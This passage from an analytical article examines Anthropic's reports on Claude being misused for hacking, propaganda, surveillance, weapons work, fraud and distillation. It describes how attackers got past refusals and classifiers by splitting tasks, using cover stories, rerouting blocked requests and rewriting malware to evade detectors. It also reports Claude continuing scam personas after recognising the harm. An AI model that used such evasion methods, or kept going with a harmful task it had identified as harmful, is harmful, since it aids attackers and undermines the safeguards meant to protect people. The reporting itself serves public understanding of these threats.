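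Later evidence has not settled the attribution. Anthropic mentions the case again in its September 2026 report, but there it is repeating its own finding. No victim or government agency seems to have publicly confirmed the campaign.

### Ordinary tools and doubtful novelty

Beaumont's other objection was that the attackers used off-the-shelf methods that security products already detect. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes a post in which he concluded that the operational impact "should likely be zero". Anthropic also describes the group's toolkit as overwhelmingly open-source in its report, but it argues that this makes the case more worrying because other attackers could assemble the same tools. At the congressional hearing, Michael Coates, a former head of security at Mozilla who now invests in security start-ups, accepted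 that the methods might not be new but called the use of AI to coordinate them a critical development.

Beaumont is right that a well-defended organization would not need a new kind of alarm, but many organizations are not well defended. Daniel Card, another critic of the report, complained that most organizations can't get staff to choose decent passwords or patch the servers they know about. He meant that they have bigger worries than AI. But the same neglect makes it useful for an attacker to try familiar methods on 30 targets at once, and the campaign got into a few of them.

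Card also called the whole thing "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but shared some of the concerns about transparency. Her criticism, more specific than Card's and harder to answer, was that nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks AI had really accelerated, compared with standard tools, or how often people had to intervene. Graham's testimony later listed which kinds of decision needed a person's approval, but he did not say how often an operator had to correct or restart Claude. Anthropic's remarks to the Wall Street Journal suggest that this happened, since they give "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" as an example of what an operator might tell the model.

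Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else. But other people had got similar results. Researchers at New York University had already used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. In December, Coates told Congress about a new Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers on a live network, and 82% of the vulnerabilities it reported were valid. Neither experiment confirms what happened in September, but together they make Anthropic's account plausible.

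Volexity and OpenAI had both reported in October that suspected Chinese hackers were using language models. Anthropic claimed only that its case was the first documented large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention". Whether that is true depends on what counts as substantial. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thought the case showed that hackers could now hand over large parts of their work to AI, but that "human orchestration still anchors key elements".

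### Why build such a model?

Anthropic itself asked why anyone should keep developing and releasing AI models if people can misuse them for attacks on this scale. It answered that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it "crucial for cyber defense". As an example, it said its own investigators had used Claude extensively to analyze the data from this case.

The answer is reasonable but incomplete. Defenders need to find the same weaknesses that attackers look for, and Anthropic could not keep AI out of attackers' hands by withdrawing Claude, since other companies would still sell capable models. But Anthropic did not try to show that defenders gain more than attackers, and Coates gave Congress a reason to doubt it, at least in the short run. He cited Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches, in which organizations fully fixed only about 54% of vulnerabilities in the devices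 at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days. Attackers can begin mass exploitation of a known flaw in a median of five days. Finding flaws faster won't help defenders much if repairs still take a month. Royal Hansen of Google told the same hearing that AI should speed up repairs too, and described CodeMender, a Google project that works on this.

### Murphy, LeCun and regulatory capture

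Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, responded to the report by calling for tougher AI regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. LeCun accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar charge against the company, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

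International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* presents LeCun's reply as a challenge to the attribution to China, but the words it quotes are about Anthropic's motives. LeCun did also repost a thread by the commentator Arnaud Bertrand, who had asked Claude to look for evidence in Anthropic's report. Claude could only assess what Anthropic had published, which was widely considered thin.

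Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI, as did LeCun's employer, which had released models for anyone to download. His specific charge is less convincing. When Graham addressed Congress a month later, he asked for government testing of models, more sharing of threat intelligence, tools for defenders and controls on chip exports. He also recommended light-touch transparency rules for the largest developers. None of these would ban open models, although mandatory testing could burden them, depending on how Congress wrote the law. The attackers had also used a closed model, which makes the case an odd choice for an attack on open models.

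### The hearing in Congress

On 26 November, three Republican chairmen on the House Homeland Security Committee wrote to Anthropic, Google and the encryption company Quantum Xchange to ask for testimony. The headline of the House Committee on Homeland Security's announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), calls the operation "AI-assisted, partially autonomous", which is more cautious than much of what followed. Briefly's *Anthropic CEO called to testify before Congress about Chinese AI cyberattack* excerpts an Axios story about the letters, which quotes a description of "nearly an entire cyber operation with minimal human involvement". The chairmen had asked for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but Graham appeared in his place on 17 December.

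Several members went further than Anthropic's evidence. Josh Brecheen, one of the chairmen, said the case showed that complex attacks could run with "little to no human interaction", although Graham had stressed in his written testimony that this one needed a person at several points. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, called it an AI-powered attack "against our country", but Graham had described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Anthropic has not named the companies, some of which may be American. No member questioned Graham about the evidence for the attribution.

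Magaziner pressed Graham on why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham blamed the attackers' hidden network, the harmless-looking pieces of work and the false story about security testing. Magaziner thought a request to find one's own vulnerabilities should trigger an immediate flag. But honest security staff make that request all the time, so flagging every one would overwhelm investigators with false alarms. Anthropic said it had improved its classifiers since the attack and was prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. It didn't say how much sooner these measures would have caught GTG-1002.

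Much of the discussion was about chips. Magaziner and Shri Thanedar, another Democrat, attacked President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. Graham agreed that the United States should keep its lead in computing power, a position Anthropic already held. Export controls would not have stopped GTG-1002, which used an American model on American infrastructure. But Graham and Coates worried that, with enough chips, Chinese labs could later train equally capable models, and that American companies could not put safeguards on those models or see who was misusing them.

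Participants agreed more broadly about sharing information. Thanedar wanted a long extension of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they share data about threats and was due to expire on 30 January 2026. Hansen and Coates supported him. Graham asked for formal channels between AI labs and the government, but when a member asked how much of such misuse DHS and CISA could see, he said he didn't know. Andy Ogles, who chaired the session, closed by proposing a working group of outside experts to report to Congress.

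## The 2026 reports: 832 banned accounts and seven kinds of harm

Most of Anthropic's evidence from 2025 came from individual cases. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published an analysis of 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done, picked out the attack techniques and matched them to the ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. Verizon used eleven months of the data in its 2026 report on data breaches.

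The study appeared on the website of the Frontier Red Team, which Logan Graham leads. Guru and colleagues chose 832 accounts with enough detail to map, so the accounts are not a random sample of banned hackers. The selection probably favours people who did a lot with Claude over people whom an automated check stopped early.

### How the risk score works

Each account received a score from 0 to 100, which Anthropic calls ARiES (AI Risk Enablement Score). The score adds up ratings of how threatening the actor is, how much the model contributed to the harm the actor asked for, and the actual or potential impact.

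Security specialists traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the risk zero. Anthropic adds the scores instead because it wanted to notice people such as a malware author with no known victim. For example, hypothetical scores of 30, 30 and 0 multiply to 0 but add up to 60. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the total measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

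Most of the 832 banned accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% developed capabilities, nearly always malware, and 84% sought help with evading defences. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or getting from one machine to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Technical skill and the number of techniques used were only weakly related to risk, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.27.

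GTG-1002, the group behind the November 2025 espionage campaign, scored 100 and used 30 techniques. The median was 16, but several low-risk actors used more than 30. Guru and colleagues concluded that the group was dangerous because of the software that chained its techniques together, which ATT&CK has no category for. They are discussing possible additions with MITRE. The case is a good argument against judging attackers by how many techniques they use, but it is a poor test of the score because Anthropic already regarded GTG-1002 as exceptional and would have had reason to distrust a formula that ranked it low.

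### Did the attackers become more dangerous?

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half-year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations, but concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. If investigators get better at spotting attackers operating inside a victim's network, more of those accounts will end up in the data even if attackers behave as before. The study also reports that the total number of such attackers is growing, but a selected group of accounts can't show that.

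The techniques changed less than the scores. Searching for user accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12%. The median number of techniques stayed at 16. A small change in behaviour can still move many accounts into a higher tier if they were near the boundary.

Some of the results may also follow from how Anthropic designed the score. Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement and similar techniques carry the highest risk weight, which helps explain why people who use them score highly. They checked whether technical skill was distorting the results and found that removing it barely changed the ranking, but they describe no similar check for the hands-on techniques. The move towards live intrusions is probably real, since it also appears in the technique counts, but the 1.7-fold rise doesn't measure how much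 more dangerous hackers became.

### A Russian espionage group and a lone hacktivist

Anthropic published its next case report on 10 September 2026. It covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation. The only misuse involving Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, was one distillation case.

The longest hacking case concerns GTG-20006, which spied mainly on Ukrainian and European officials and on drone manufacturers. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the US government has tied Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters.

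GTG-20006 automated most of its work, from setting up phishing sites to sorting stolen files. AI agents monitored whether security products recognized its malware, and rewrote the malware until those products no longer recognized it. Anthropic argues that such an attacker can, "at least in theory", get past new defences faster than defenders can build them. The group stole email from at least eight organizations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

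It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and diverted guests to its own servers, looking for people connected with Ukraine. Microsoft had described this method in July under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft's description is outside support for Anthropic's account of the hacking, but it doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. The number of victims is also uncertain. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 20 organizations, but Anthropic's count includes targets of planning and reconnaissance.

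GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist breached at least 14. With Claude's help, the hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in common website software and took 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases. They then combined stolen records with older leaks in a dark-web search engine that let anyone look up people linked to the targeted political movement.

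This case is good evidence that one person can now do what used to take a team, because it involves successful break-ins and finished software. It is weaker evidence about beginners. Anthropic writes that AI is turning low-level hacktivists into advanced threats, but offers little evidence of what this hacktivist could do without Claude.

Other hackers were just as quick. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organizations in about 34 hours. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying and failing to reach an unreleased Claude model. GTG-10007, a Chinese group that included two undergraduates, found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. Anthropic calls that operation espionage, but the group focused its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which would be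 unusual for foreign intelligence work.

### Seventy news sites with few readers

Like the influence service in the March 2025 report, GTG-54002 sold propaganda to clients. Anthropic traced it to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The operator used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real journalism with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. About 70 fake news sites published the results under the names of invented reporters. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts posted comments.

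The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most attracted little visible engagement. Anthropic put the network in the second of the Breakout Scale's six categories and says it disrupted the operation before it could build an audience. The dates suggest the operation was failing anyway. The sites were publishing by 11 September 2025, and the report covers disruptions from December onwards, so they had nearly three months to find readers. Outsiders can check parts of this case because Anthropic published a sample of the sites and their X accounts. Anthropic could not establish who was paying.

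Most of the nine influence operations found little or no real audience. The widest reach came through state media, such as the radio station that carried Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic. People aligned with the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, caused a different kind of harm by cloning an activist's Telegram account and using Claude to talk to his contacts.

Anthropic contradicts itself about one potentially serious result. It says in its overview that an operation's ghost-written testimony was "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its case study of an operation it links to United Arab Emirates officials, it says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience.

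### A surveillance system that outlived the ban

The consultant in Mali, GTG-50027, used Claude to do most of the engineering on Lakana 360, a platform that, according to Anthropic, monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The platform can collect calls and texts, recognize a person's voice after they change SIM cards, and flag people who use VPNs. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had Claude remove the check for a court order from the part of the platform that writes a dossier on any phone number.

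The 25 million figure counts the SIM cards the system can reach, and Anthropic does not say how many people the intelligence service has investigated with it. Claude's contribution is easier to see here than in most cases, because one subscriber produced a national system. The ban left the finished system in place, and bans work better against people who need Claude every day, such as scammers whose chatbots run on it.

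Jacob Klein told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). One Chinese religious-affairs unit, which once had many teams of analysts, now produces thousands of investigations a month from a single office. Outside evidence supported Anthropic's account of another case, in which a vendor used Claude to profile people in Iran and the Gulf. The vendor's activity closely matched a leaked company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023.

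Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, listed an Iranian case first among the most alarming cases. The actor had used Claude to compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces, drawing on public sources such as photo captions and ship transponders. Anthropic reports no attack that used this material.

### Weapons, viruses and dating apps

Six cases involve conventional weapons. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. Freelancers in Russia designed a drone swarm that could select human targets by itself, and got as far as running simulations and loading code onto real circuit boards. In the other Russian case, users sought dual-use goods for defence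 customers. In the three Chinese cases, users produced an anti-torpedo proposal, software for suppressing air defences and intelligence briefings on microwave weapons.

The Frontier Red Team developed tests of weapons engineering and of finding human targets to accompany these cases, and found that models were making consistent progress in simulations. Klein told Reuters that models from a year earlier would have been worse at improving the software on a drone or missile. The tests show that models are getting better at this work, and the cases show that weapons developers want their help, but neither shows that Claude has made a weapon in the field more effective.

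Anthropic's five biology cases all involve working scientists. After classifiers blocked a grant application about enhancing a mosquito-borne virus, the developer of a platform for virus researchers built a way to send such requests to a competitor's model. A bird flu researcher could use only Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged their help mainly clerical. Opus 5, a much newer model, drafted an entire poxvirus grant application in about an hour. The classifier, which Anthropic had designed to stop novices from making known weapons, blocked little of the work of two researchers studying venoms and toxins. None of the cases includes evidence that anyone made a weapon.

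The only fraud case, GTG-15001, was a China-based studio with more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Claude played over 4,700 personas that exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. The studio paid real people to handle video calls, which made the apps more convincing. The operation was much larger than the romance-scam bot of August 2025. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per user. Anthropic does not say how much money users lost.

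### The distillation charges

Anthropic had accused Chinese labs before September. In February, it said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

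By September, Anthropic had accused seven labs and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. The table shows Anthropic's totals for five of the labs. The daily averages are calculated from those totals, assuming that "May to July" means all three months.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
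| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because the periods differ. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Anthropic doesn't explain why Alibaba's total grew from 29 million to 151 million between two overlapping periods. Traffic may have surged over the summer, or investigators may have linked more accounts to the company. The traffic is also hard to divide between labs because some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

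These figures count conversations and do not measure how much the Chinese models improved. According to Anthropic, Alibaba instructed Claude to write out its reasoning and used the transcripts to train several versions of Qwen. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect them.

Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude and presenting its answers as coming from their models. In ten days, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Some of these requests contained sensitive material, including surveillance footage from a user whom Anthropic thinks was linked to the Chinese military. DeepSeek allegedly passed on working passwords for a Russian government database.

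The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters on the day of the report. The day before, the Associated Press had asked DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) about an advisory in which the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA made similar accusations. None of them immediately responded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The advisory gives some support to Anthropic's claims, though the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' data.

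China's Ministry of Commerce called the US government's charges groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) printed the ministry's position under a headline about Anthropic's report, although the ministry was responding to the US government. The ministry's argument is right about distillation in general, but it does not cover fake accounts or the relaying of customers' data.

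Anthropic has a lot to gain from these accusations. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was winning users in the United States as a cheaper alternative, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. The claim that rivals copy Claude and leak their customers' data could influence buyers, investors and lawmakers. In June, Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian was hardly neutral either, and SenseTime was among the labs Anthropic accused in September.

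In July, researchers complained that US claims against Kimi K3 lacked evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Anthropic has since given dates, volumes and methods, which makes its charges easier for the companies to rebut. But it has not published the account records or logs that would let outsiders test the attributions.

### Where the safeguards failed

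Anthropic admits failures in most parts of the September report. When an actor linked to Chinese security agencies asked for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as people to control. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions without intervention.

Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the developer got further by splitting the work into small pieces. The Yemeni cell did the same. In the dating apps, Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway, including when users disclosed serious illness.

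These failures all happen because a request for a web page or a friendly message looks harmless, and its purpose becomes clear only when someone examines many requests together. Better refusals can't fully solve that. Anthropic has added a classifier for weapons and explosives work, but it is also relying more on checking who its users are. It can now require suspicious accounts to verify their identity, and it wants to offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

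### Indicators and reactions

The indicators Anthropic published this time include server addresses, domains, malware names and fake social media accounts. Defenders and researchers can search for these but can't use them to tell how much of an operation Claude carried out.

News coverage sometimes made the safeguards sound more effective than they were. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, credits the company in its headline with blocking misuse that could have supported biological weapons. Classifiers blocked the most sensitive requests in some cases, but in others Claude helped for weeks before Anthropic banned the accounts.

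The report also came out during a wider political argument about AI. Two days earlier, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had announced his resignation, accusing the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Basu reported that a bipartisan group in the House wanted to cancel the recess until Congress acted on AI safety, but warnings about human extinction had started that debate before the report.

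Basu also described AI labs as "unlikely intelligence agencies", because they can see threats while people are still preparing them. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, worried about the power this gives them. He told the Associated Press that companies such as Anthropic were making value judgements for all of society without democratic oversight. The biology cases illustrate his point, since Anthropic decided for itself which scientists' work looked dangerous.
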